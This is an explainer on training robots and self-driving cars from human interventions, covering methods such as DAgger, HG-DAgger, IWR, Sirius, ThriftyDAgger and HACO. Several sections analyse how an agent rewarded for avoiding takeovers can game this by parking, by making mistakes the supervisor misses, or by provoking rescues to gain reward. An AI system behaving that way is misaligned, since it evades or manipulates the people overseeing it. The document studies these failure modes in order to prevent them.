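# Training robots on human interventions, and whether they learn to make fewer mistakes or to avoid being corrected

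## What is a human intervention in robot learning, and what can a robot learn from it?

A human intervention in robot learning occurs when a person stops or overrides a robot while it is acting. The person may grab the steering wheel of a self-driving car, push a robot arm off its path or press a stop button. Interventions are meant to prevent accidents, but researchers also use them as training data to change how the robot behaves later. Some methods train the robot to copy what the person did. Others treat the intervention itself as a bad outcome and train the robot to prevent it.

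The supervisor is the person who watches the robot and may step in, though in simulated experiments a program often fills this role. An intervention is a takeover if the supervisor steers the robot for a while before handing back control. An emergency stop only halts the robot, without showing it a better action.

### A car and its safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. When the car left its lane and could no longer recover, a safety driver took control, put it back in the middle of the road and let it try again. The car learned by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent (here the car) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical score.

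The state is the information the agent acts on. In the Twizy, this was the image from one roof camera, together with the speed and steering angle. An action was a steering angle and a target speed. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, was a small neural network. After every step the agent receives a reward, which Kendall and colleagues set equal to forward speed. The attempt, or episode, ended when the safety driver intervened, so the total reward was roughly the distance the car drove on its own. An intervention therefore lowered the total even without an explicit penalty, because the car missed the reward it would have received by driving on.

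A driving agent that considered only its next reward would keep going fast even when it was about to crash. Reinforcement learning therefore maximizes a sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, which gives a reward ten steps away about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so a car with γ = 0.9 plans as if the drive will last about ten more steps.

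A safety driver takes over a few seconds after the steering mistake, so the learning method has to link the takeover to that earlier action. Many methods do this with a critic, a learned function that estimates the future reward that follows a given action in a given state. If steering left on a bend tends to end in a takeover five steps later, the critic's estimate for steering left there falls, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

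On-policy reinforcement learning methods learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, while off-policy methods can also use data from elsewhere. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training learns more from each sample by reusing stored experience. During a takeover the actions come from the human, so a reinforcement learning method that learns from them has to be off-policy or treat them separately.

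The best version of the Twizy's system, which first compressed the camera images, drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 practice episodes, or about 15 minutes. A version that learned from raw pixels practised for 35 episodes and still needed one takeover in its test. For comparison, holding the wheel straight at constant speed led to 11 takeovers, and random steering led to 34. These figures are from the best run of each version, on one short road and one simple task.

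### Why copying a good driver is not enough

A more obvious way to teach a car is to record a good driver and train the policy to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded state. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and it needs no reward. But good drivers stay in the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. When a small steering error puts the learner there, it has little relevant training data, so it makes a larger error and ends up in a state even less like those in the recordings.

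*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how bad this can get. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1, then over a task of T steps the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The T is squared because the chance of making any mistake during the task is at most about Tε, and in the worst case the first mistake ruins all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the excess can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200.

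Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstration. The learner then drives, making its own mistakes, while the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. A new policy is trained on these labelled states and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the data cover the places where the learner's own errors take it, including the verge.

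For the best policy in the resulting series, the excess cost is at most uTε plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to the task length T instead of T². The term ε measures the learners' disagreement with the expert on the states the learners visit, which may be harder than those on the expert's own route. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. It stays small on a wide road, where a good driver corrects a swerve within a few steps. But if a swerve can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

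In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that with discrete states and actions, a different training loss can eliminate the harmful dependence on task length, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports. For continuous control, which includes steering, the same paper cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure avoids this. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), performance fell sharply with task length under copying and less so under DAgger. The paper's favoured explanation is that the learner could not represent the expert's behaviour, which more recordings of the same kind would not fix. There is therefore still good reason to train a robot that steers or grasps on its own mistakes.

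In DAgger, a human driver labels states while the car ignores the wheel, so the driver can't feel the effect of steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this degrades the labels, because people rely on such feedback, and that leaving a half-trained car in sole control is dangerous. In their method, the human watches, takes over when the car enters an unsafe region, and keeps exclusive control until handing it back. On this view, interventions are safer than DAgger's constant requests for labels and require less labelling. The human's choice of when to intervene also provides information that a DAgger label lacks.

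### What the supervisor gives away

Suppose the safety driver does nothing for twenty seconds, takes the wheel as the car drifts towards the kerb, steers back to the middle of the lane and lets go. The steering shows one way to recover. The timing of the takeover suggests that something in the preceding second or two was unacceptable. The twenty seconds without intervention suggest that the driving until then was good enough, even if the driver would have done it differently. An emergency stop would also show when the driver did and didn't intervene, but not what the car should have done instead.

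Each inference rests on an assumption. A lack of intervention means approval only if the driver was watching. To learn from the moment of takeover, someone must decide how far back to look for its cause. The steering is worth copying only if the driver steers well under pressure, and Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) doubt this in *RLIF*. They point out that people often find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have learned to stay out of such situations.

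*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) provides direct evidence that the timing of an intervention and the correction that follows carry different information. Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm moving objects, and used them to train models of how highly a person rated the robot's behaviour at each instant. They trained one model only on the run-up to each intervention, assuming that the person's rating fell steadily until they stepped in. They trained another only on what came afterwards, assuming that the person preferred the corrected path, point by point, to the one the robot had planned.

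The run-up model was better at forecasting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the correction model. The correction model was slightly better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. A combination of the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections it had not been trained on. Wang and Fitzgerald used the models to predict people's behavior and did not train a robot with them, so they did not test whether the extra information produces better robots.

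### Three ways to use an intervention

The most direct way for a robot to learn from an intervention is to copy the human's actions. HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, stores the human's actions during takeovers, adds them to the demonstrations and retrains the policy. The policy learns nothing from the periods when the human does not intervene, and its training does not penalise takeovers.

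Alternatively, the intervention can serve as a penalty. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 for the step that led to an intervention and 0 for every other step. HACO, a method for simulated driving, assigns a cost to the takeover. A critic spreads the penalty over earlier actions, so the agent learns to avoid whatever tends to make the supervisor step in. In RLIF, the supervisor has to judge reasonably well when things are going wrong but doesn't have to be good at controlling the robot.

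Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turn the intervention into constraints on values. Their robot gives every action a in every state s a score Q(s, a), on which high is bad, and picks the action with the lowest score. Training looks for scores that satisfy these conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B wherever the supervisor stayed silent, with B a fixed threshold;
- Q(s, a) > B for the steps just before the takeover;
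- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every alternative a′, where a is what the supervisor did in state s.

Each violated condition adds a loss that grows with the size of the violation. The method has no critic to assign blame to earlier steps, so the designer sets by hand how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, about three metres of travel, because their one-tenth-scale car planned 15 steps ahead. If the supervisor has only an emergency stop, the last condition no longer applies, but they prove that the threshold conditions alone can still yield a near-optimal policy, in the limited sense that it stays within "good enough" behaviour.

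Only some methods that learn from interventions give the robot a reason to avoid them. RLIF and HACO penalise the takeover itself, and Expert Intervention Learning marks the steps before it as bad, which has a similar effect. HG-DAgger does neither. Spencer and colleagues construct a case in which a robot copies every recovery perfectly but is still arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that need one. In their test on a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving with fewer human-controlled steps than their own method (223 against 311), but its final driving was jerkier because it had trained largely on swerves back to safety.

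### What a falling intervention rate can mean

Developers often track the intervention rate, the share of steps or episodes in which the supervisor intervenes. They hope it will fall, and it can under any of these methods. In the last training round of HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the car needed less help, although training hadn't penalised it for needing help.

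A car may also need fewer takeovers because it no longer attempts the difficult part of the drive. Kendall and colleagues recognised that their own reward, the distance travelled before the driver intervenes, could lead to this kind of task avoidance. The car may learn to avoid hard manoeuvres, such as right turns across traffic in Britain. Their reward did at least encourage forward movement. If the reward is instead −1 for interventions and 0 for everything else, a parked car gets the highest possible score as long as the supervisor leaves it parked.

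Or the robot may keep making mistakes that the supervisor misses. A reviewer of the 2020 conference version of the work by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues objected that people cannot attend to a robot constantly, and that a lapse of one or two seconds can matter in a car. If training makes the robot's mistakes less likely to be noticed but no rarer, the result is attention avoidance. The supervisor's standards can also become more lenient or stricter. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, sometimes needlessly, when a robot looks competent.

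Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. Counting takeovers can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators also have to measure collisions and completed journeys separately, and know whether the training rewarded good driving or only the absence of takeovers.

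## What does a robot learn by copying the human's corrections?

HG-DAgger trains the robot only to copy the human and never penalises takeovers, so it shows how far imitation alone can reduce them.

### The training loop

Kelly and colleagues assume that the supervisor has a rough idea of which states are safe. They call these states the permitted set, P, and describe the supervisor's decisions with a gating function g(x), which is 0 when the state x lies inside P and 1 when it lies outside. Nobody programs g or writes down P. The function simply records whether the human has the wheel. During training, the car's action at time t comes from a combined rollout policy:

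π(xₜ) = g(xₜ) · π_H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) · π_N(oₜ)

Here π_H is the human's policy and π_N is the learner's. Because g is always 0 or 1, only one of the two drives at any moment. DAgger can also let the expert drive some of the time, but it makes a weighted random choice at every step about whose action the car executes, which a person at the wheel may feel as lag. The human responds to the full state x, while the learner receives only an observation o, which in the driving experiment consisted of seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane.

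The program stores data only when g = 1, recording the observation and the human's action. After each round, it retrains the policy on all the data collected so far, as DAgger does.

The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of the proposed angles and the variance of the proposed speeds, and define "doubt" as the square root of the sum of the squares of these two variances. Doubt tends to be high in situations that the training data hardly cover. The program logs the doubt at every takeover, and after training it sets a threshold τ equal to the mean of the last quarter of the log. With 40 takeovers, τ would be the mean of the last ten values. The late entries are the most relevant because they come from policies that resemble the finished one.

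The threshold τ estimates where the permitted set ends. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below τ, and 7.5 in states above it. Road departures rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per kilometre. The takeovers therefore yielded a usable warning signal, but HG-DAgger does not train the policy on it. Kelly and colleagues used it to assess the finished policy and suggested that a later system could use it to hand control to a more cautious controller.

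### The driving experiment

The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, placed about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 expert labels. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from this policy and went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each.

In simulation, on eight fixed obstacle layouts, collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with behavioral cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the car responded less to the human's steering.

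Kelly and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a real car, a safety driver and simulated obstacles. They recorded 5,000 samples per method, roughly a kilometre of driving. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was about 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was. A difference of one collision and one road departure is too small to rank HG-DAgger above DAgger, and they treat the road test only as a reason for further trials.

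### Recovering from mistakes without learning to avoid them

In HG-DAgger, a human takeover starts the recording and adds an entry to the doubt log. The takeover itself is not part of the loss, which only compares the policy's actions with the human's on the stored pairs, so the training objective is the same whether the policy needed one rescue or fifty. Training therefore doesn't reward the car for parking where nobody will intervene or for making its errors harder to notice.

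Takeovers can still fall steeply under this kind of training. In *Recova* (2026), a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile over four rounds of DAgger fine-tuning. A human took over in seven of the eight episodes in the first round and in none of the seven in the fourth. Meanwhile, the share of episodes the policy completed on its own rose from 12.5% to 85.7%, so the robot was not reducing takeovers by avoiding the task.

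HG-DAgger is simple, but it discards the robot's driving before each takeover, including the mistake that made the takeover necessary. A robot can therefore copy every recovery and still keep needing them, as in a case that Spencer and colleagues constructed. A survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), concludes that HG-DAgger teaches recovery from errors but not how to stay within the target area. That conclusion is too strong for the original HG-DAgger experiment, which kept 10,000 labels of ordinary driving in the training set. It fits Spencer and colleagues' small-car experiment better, because their learners started with a single demonstration.

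*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect on a real robot arm. The four tasks included folding a towel and cooking in a toy kitchen, where the arm had to put a pot on the stove, place a carrot in it and close the lid. For "reactive" corrections, the operator watched the arm and took over when an error happened or looked likely. For "proactive" corrections, the operator wore a headset that showed the arm's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, and could step in before the arm carried out a bad plan.

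Jiang and colleagues then counted how often the trained robot made recovery motions when nothing had gone wrong. In successful runs, policies trained on proactive corrections made about a tenth as many of these unnecessary recoveries as policies trained on reactive corrections. Evidently, a policy that learns by copying recoveries can also make them when they aren't needed.

But under HG-DAgger, proactive corrections raised the success rate on only two of the four tasks. They made no difference on a third and did slightly worse on towel folding (40% against 48%, with 25 trials each). A mixture of the two kinds of correction beat either kind alone on all four tasks, so some practice at recovering is useful.

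Jiang and colleagues got better results from the proactive data with a different loss, which trains the policy to favour the human's actions over the plan the human rejected in the same situation. On identical data, this raised success from 40% to 68% on towel folding and from 28% to 52% on the carrot task. The loss penalises particular plans, not the takeover itself. It was also sensitive to the data mixture. With the mixture that had suited HG-DAgger, the policy failed every trial of the carrot task.

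### Putting the timing back

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keep the robot's own actions in the training data as well as the human's. They reason that a policy retrained without its own past behaviour may change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes for which no corrections exist. They also observe that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, and hand back control afterwards, so the timing of the interventions shows which parts of the task need precision.

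Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), draws equal numbers of training samples from the human's stretches of control and the robot's, and minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where the first pair of state and action comes from an intervention and the second from the robot's own control. If the data contain 9,000 robot samples and 1,000 human ones, each human sample effectively counts nine times as much.

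In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues started from 30 demonstrations and ran three rounds of interventions. On a task that required threading a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded in 87.3% of trials and HG-DAgger in 75.3%. On the coffee machine task, with three different operators, IWR succeeded in 87.5% and HG-DAgger in 69.6%. A version of IWR that kept the robot's actions but not the equal weighting reached only 74.7% on threading, so keeping those actions was not enough by itself. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to the data that HG-DAgger had collected for threading, it again reached 87.3%, which suggests that IWR did better because of how it used the data.

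IWR has an obvious weakness: among the robot actions that it copies are the ones that made the human step in. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, address this with Sirius, which sorts every sample into one of four classes:

- human demonstrations;
- human actions during interventions;
- ordinary robot actions;
- robot actions just before an intervention.

Each sample in class c gets the weight P\*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P\*(c) is the share the designer wants. Liu and colleagues raise interventions to a half, leave demonstrations at their natural share, set the pre-intervention class to zero and give the rest to ordinary robot actions. If the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 65% ordinary robot actions and 5% pre-intervention actions, the weights are 1, 5, about 0.46 and 0, respectively.

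The last class covers the 15 robot actions before each takeover, or about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. Each task had only one operator, and the right window probably varies from person to person. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which builds on HG-DAgger, models a distracted expert as someone who reacts only once errors have become critical, or not at all. With such a supervisor, a two-second window could miss many bad actions, which would stay in the data as if the supervisor had approved them.

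Sirius outperformed IWR on two simulated and two real tasks. Liu and colleagues report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware over the previous best methods. Treating the pre-intervention actions like any other robot actions made the policy worse. The share of human-controlled samples fell over the rounds, and by more than it did under IWR.

One stated aim of Sirius is to reduce the human's workload, but its loss has no term for that. The zero weight removes the suspect actions from the examples to copy, but does not push the policy away from them as a penalty would. Liu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method on the same data, with a reward of −0.25 for pre-intervention states, +0.25 for intervention states and 1 for completing the task. It did much worse than Sirius. They attribute this to the critic having few failures to learn from, because the human's rescues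 make every attempt in the data end in success.

Liu and colleagues' tests of limited storage also suggest that takeovers are valuable training data. When storage was full, they deleted the attempts with the fewest interventions first. The policy did at least as well with the remaining 15% of the data on one task and 30% on the other as it did with all the data. Other deletion rules, including random deletion, did worse.

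### Teaching from the second before a takeover

Leaving the actions before a takeover out of the training data keeps the robot from copying them, but it doesn't show the robot what to do instead, because the human had not yet taken control. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user says what went wrong, and the system uses this description to relabel the data from just before the intervention, with the aim of teaching the robot to pre-empt the mistake.

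Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, apply a similar idea to driving with TakeVLA. TakeVLA builds on a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a text instruction, writes a short explanation of what to do, and then produces a driving path that depends on that explanation. The supervisor is a program with full access to the simulator's data. It takes over for 2.5 seconds if the car fails to slow down when it should, is within a second of colliding, or is stuck in dense traffic.

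During the takeover, the model learns from the program's driving. For the one second before the takeover, it learns only from a sentence that reflects the coming problem, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. In a final stage, the model trains by reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the program's path, but not for the takeover itself.

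Gao and colleagues added these components one at a time and tested each version on 220 simulated routes. Time to collision is the average number of seconds until the car would hit a road user ahead if both kept their current speeds, so a larger value means a wider safety margin.

| Training after the first round | Routes completed without violations | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
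| Takeover data | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Takeover data with more urgent wording | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| The same, with pre-takeover sentences | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Copying the takeovers produced most of the improvement in the success rate. The pre-takeover sentences hardly changed that rate but widened the safety margin, as expected if they teach the car to react earlier. After three rounds, the full method completed 73.73% of routes, and its time to collision was 11.76% longer than the original model's.

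The proportion of takeover data mattered here too. Performance was best when takeover and pre-takeover samples together made up a fifth of the training data, and worst when they made up all of it. A model trained only on these samples apparently loses some of its ordinary driving skill.

Older ways of using takeovers are also still in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, includes a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger among its comparison methods. This version trains only on the stretches that a human controlled, and it skips the first few samples of each takeover so that the policy does not imitate the supervisor's first moments at the controls.

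### When the robot calls for help

HG-DAgger requires someone to watch the robot all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) instead let the robot request a takeover when its situation is either novel or risky. They measure novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, much like the doubt in HG-DAgger. They define risk as 1 − Q, where Q is a critic's estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task, discounted for delay. Risk matters because a robot can be likely to fail even in a familiar situation, for example when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over.

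The supervisor specifies a budget, such as requesting help at 1% of steps, and the program sets both thresholds to match it. The budget then largely determines how often the human intervenes, so a low intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean the robot is competent. The critic only decides when to ask for help, while the policy still learns by copying the human and isn't penalised for needing help.

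In a simulated peg-insertion task, the trained policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But the human had supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger, so part of the gain may come from having more data to copy. On a physical cable-routing task with similar amounts of human control, the trained policy succeeded 12 times out of 15 and HG-DAgger 10 times.

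The advantage was clearer when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, with 7.9 interventions, while the participants also played a memory card game. They completed only 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, with 10.6 interventions, although the participants had no other task.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, ask when a request for help yields the most useful demonstration. In one simulated task, they varied the step at which an expert program took over and kept the total number of expert actions constant. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert took over immediately, and in 78% when it took over at step 80. An early takeover uses many of the expert actions on things the robot can already do, while a late one may begin too late to show the behaviour the robot needed to see.

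One robot calls for help when the internal features of its vision-language-action model differ from those in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold. After each takeover, the program lowers the threshold if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, because the call came too late, and raises it if the expert did what the robot would have done anyway, because the call came too early.

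Across 15 combinations of task and model, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13. The human-gated version of DAgger did worse than plain copying of complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15, even though both used the same number of expert actions. For that comparison, Zhao and colleagues used a script instead of real people. It took over after a predefined sign of failure, so the human-gated method received late rescues by design. Its poor results illustrate the drawbacks of learning from late rescues, but are weaker evidence about attentive supervisors, who can step in sooner. In a physical cable-insertion test, human-gated DAgger came second, behind TimelyDAgger and ahead of complete demonstrations. Late takeovers in that test forced the expert to realign the connector and try again, which used up some of the limited number of expert actions.

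## How is a takeover turned into a cost, and why?

A robot that only copies the human has nothing to gain or lose from a takeover. This changes once a critic estimates the future value of the robot's actions. The training data include driving by both the robot and the human, and the human usually drives better, so the robot can learn to cause takeovers if they aren't penalized.

### The incentive to provoke a rescue

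*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes this problem for HACO, its method for simulated driving. During training, a person at a steering wheel takes over when the car is about to get into trouble, so the critic learns how well the car and the human drive together. A car near the edge of the road can score well by steering off it, because this forces the human to take the wheel and drive properly, but with no human present the car leaves the road.

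The problem can also arise outside HACO. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, point out that if the same reward function scores both the agent's and the supervisor's driving, the supervisor at first earns far more than the agent, and the critic credits part of that reward to the bad action that brought the supervisor in. Suppose the agent earns 0.3 per step, the supervisor earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent keeps driving alone, its discounted return is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If it instead makes a swerve that earns nothing but causes the supervisor to drive for the next ten steps, the return is about 6.8, of which 5.9 comes from the supervisor's driving and 0.9 from the agent's driving afterwards.

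*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) considers an obvious reward scheme: +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the agent's overridden ones. The −1 was unusable because a reward-based update needs to know which state followed the action, and the car never carried out the overridden action. With only the +1, the policy learned nothing in a preliminary experiment, however much the human helped. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the agent being able to collect +1 at every step by misbehaving all the time, so that the human stayed in control.

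### HACO's three objectives

HACO uses no reward from the simulator. While the human drives, the program records both the action a_n that the agent proposed and the action a_h that the human carried out. An indicator I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q^int(s, a)

Q is a proxy value that stands in for the missing reward. H is entropy, which measures how varied the policy's actions are. Q^int is the expected future cost of takeovers. HACO and a later method, Q-OIL, both train Q and Q^int as separate critics.

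The critic for the proxy value minimises

I · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + [y − Q(s, â)]²

where â is the action that the car actually carried out. The first part lowers the score of the action that the human overrode and raises the score of the human's own. The second part makes the score of each action agree with what follows it. Its target is

y = γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where E is an average, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent would choose there. There is no reward in y, so all the information in Q comes from the human's choices during takeovers, and the target spreads it to earlier states.

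The entropy bonus, −α log π, is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so the car keeps trying different things. The human blocks the dangerous actions, and the car explores the rest.

On its own, Q would leave the loophole open, because it measures the joint driving of human and car. Q^int is there to close it:

Q^int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ · E[Q^int(s′, a′)]

Here C is the cost of a takeover at the current step. An earlier method, HIRL, also penalised interventions, but HACO differs in how it calculates the cost.

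### How much a takeover costs

HACO compares the directions of the two actions, treated as vectors:

C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cost is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

Suppose an action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, with negative acceleration for braking. The agent proposes (0.2, 0.6), a slight left turn while speeding up. If the human takes over and chooses (0.3, 0.5), the cosine is 0.36/0.369 ≈ 0.98 and the cost is about 0.02. If the human chooses (0.3, −0.5), turning the same way but braking, the cosine is −0.24/0.369 ≈ −0.65 and the cost is about 1.65, some 70 times as high.

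The formula doesn't account for the strength of an action. If the agent brakes gently in a straight line and the human slams on the brakes, the vectors point the same way and the cost is 0, even if the gentle braking would have caused a crash. The formula also needs a human action to compare with, so it doesn't work with an emergency stop.

The agent keeps proposing actions while the human drives, but HACO assigns a cost only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the human rejected the action proposed at that moment, so this is the action to discourage. Each takeover therefore incurs one cost, however long it lasts. The critic then propagates that cost back to earlier steps. With HACO's discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1.65 at the takeover still counts for about 1.49 ten steps earlier.

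A simpler design would assign a cost of 1 to every takeover, but because humans take time to react, it would sometimes punish the agent for correcting its own mistake. Suppose the car drifts towards the right-hand kerb, and half a second later the agent starts steering left. At that moment the human, reacting to the drift, grabs the wheel and also steers left. The cosine formula gives this takeover a cost close to 0 because the agent and human chose nearly the same action.

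But the cosine formula only avoids penalizing the wrong action, without identifying the right one to penalize. In this example it produces almost no cost, so the critic can propagate almost none back to the drift that caused the takeover.

### What happened in the simulator

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own road layouts. The car had to reach a destination through traffic, cones and warning triangles. They trained it on 50 scenes and tested it without a human on 50 others.

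Training with HACO lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 8,316 of those steps. The trained car reached its destination in 83% of test episodes. The best conventional reinforcement learning method, which received a hand-written reward, succeeded in 82% but needed a million steps. It also had about 2,770 collisions and similar failures during training, compared with 30 for HACO. IWR, which copies both human and robot actions but gives the human's more weight, succeeded in 64% of episodes, and HG-DAgger in 4%.

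The human drove a smaller share of the steps as training went on. After training, the car still averaged 0.79 collisions per test episode, compared with 0.16 for the human. It also drove timidly and often gave way at junctions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the human's habit of slowing the car down to rescue it.

They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of HACO | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Average test score |
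|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.79 | 349 |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 0.40 | 0.87 | 220 |
| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 0.42 | 23 |
| No takeover cost | 0.00 | 1.07 | 85 |

Without the takeover cost, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, as the argument about provoked rescues predicts. With the flat cost, it stayed at its starting point. This version had the fewest collisions of the four, so it would have ranked first on a safety score alone.

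Li and colleagues attribute the parked car to badly timed takeovers, which they say left the agent unable to work out what good driving was. The ablation doesn't isolate that cause, because a flat cost also contains no information about what the human wanted and is higher than the cosine cost whenever the human's and agent's actions roughly agree. Each altered version was trained only once, with one human.

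*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two failures. Its method keeps HACO's takeover cost and adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. With a flat cost, the car stayed where it started, and without any effort to minimise takeovers, it drove towards the boundary. The success rate was 2% in both cases, against 85% for the full method, but these were also single runs. Some of the paper's other figures are identical to those of Li and colleagues, including the success rate of 0.397 for rarer takeovers, so it is hard to tell how independent the repetition was.

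HACO's success rate is less stable than the first experiment suggests. Peng and colleagues, a team that includes all three of HACO's inventors, ran it in MetaDrive with the human using a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. The car succeeded in only 13.9% of test episodes, compared with 4.5% for HG-DAgger and 46.5% for IWR, even though the human had driven for 48% of HACO's training steps. So the takeover cost may be necessary in HACO, but it doesn't guarantee that the car learns to drive well.

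### Making the takeover a dead end

The loophole exists because the critic counts the reward earned after the human takes over, so another solution is to exclude that reward. Kendall and colleagues did this with their Twizy by ending the episode at each intervention. Parnichkun and colleagues treat each intervention as the end of the episode in the critic's calculations, so the supervisor's driving cannot add to the value of the action that led to the takeover.

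The agent also receives a special reward r^int at the moment of intervention, which must satisfy

r^int < R_min / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward that the task can give in one step. If that is −1 and γ is 0.95, r^int has to be below −20. With a milder value, the agent might prefer a takeover to a long stretch of poorly rewarded driving, because the takeover would end it. On the other hand, r^int needn't be negative. In a simulated test in which a cart balances a pole, every step earned 1, including the step with the intervention. With γ = 0.99, uninterrupted balancing is worth almost 100, so losing the rest of the episode was deterrent enough.

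Parnichkun and colleagues contrast this with two methods that let value propagate through the takeover and therefore need a further correction. IARL subtracts a constant from the reward at every step the supervisor controls, and EGPO adds a constraint that limits interventions.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, do without a critic altogether. Their small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged the robot, meaning that they switched off its autonomy and steered it back, when it hit something, entered the street or turned into a driveway. A neural network learned to take the current camera image and a planned sequence of H actions and predict the probability d̂ of being disengaged at each future step. The robot then looked for the sequence with the lowest value of

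Σ (d̂ₜ₊ₕ + α‖aₜ₊ₕ − g‖²), summed over h = 0, …, H − 1

where g is the desired direction at a junction and α is the weight given to following it. The robot compared thousands of candidate sequences, carried out the first action of the best one and planned again.

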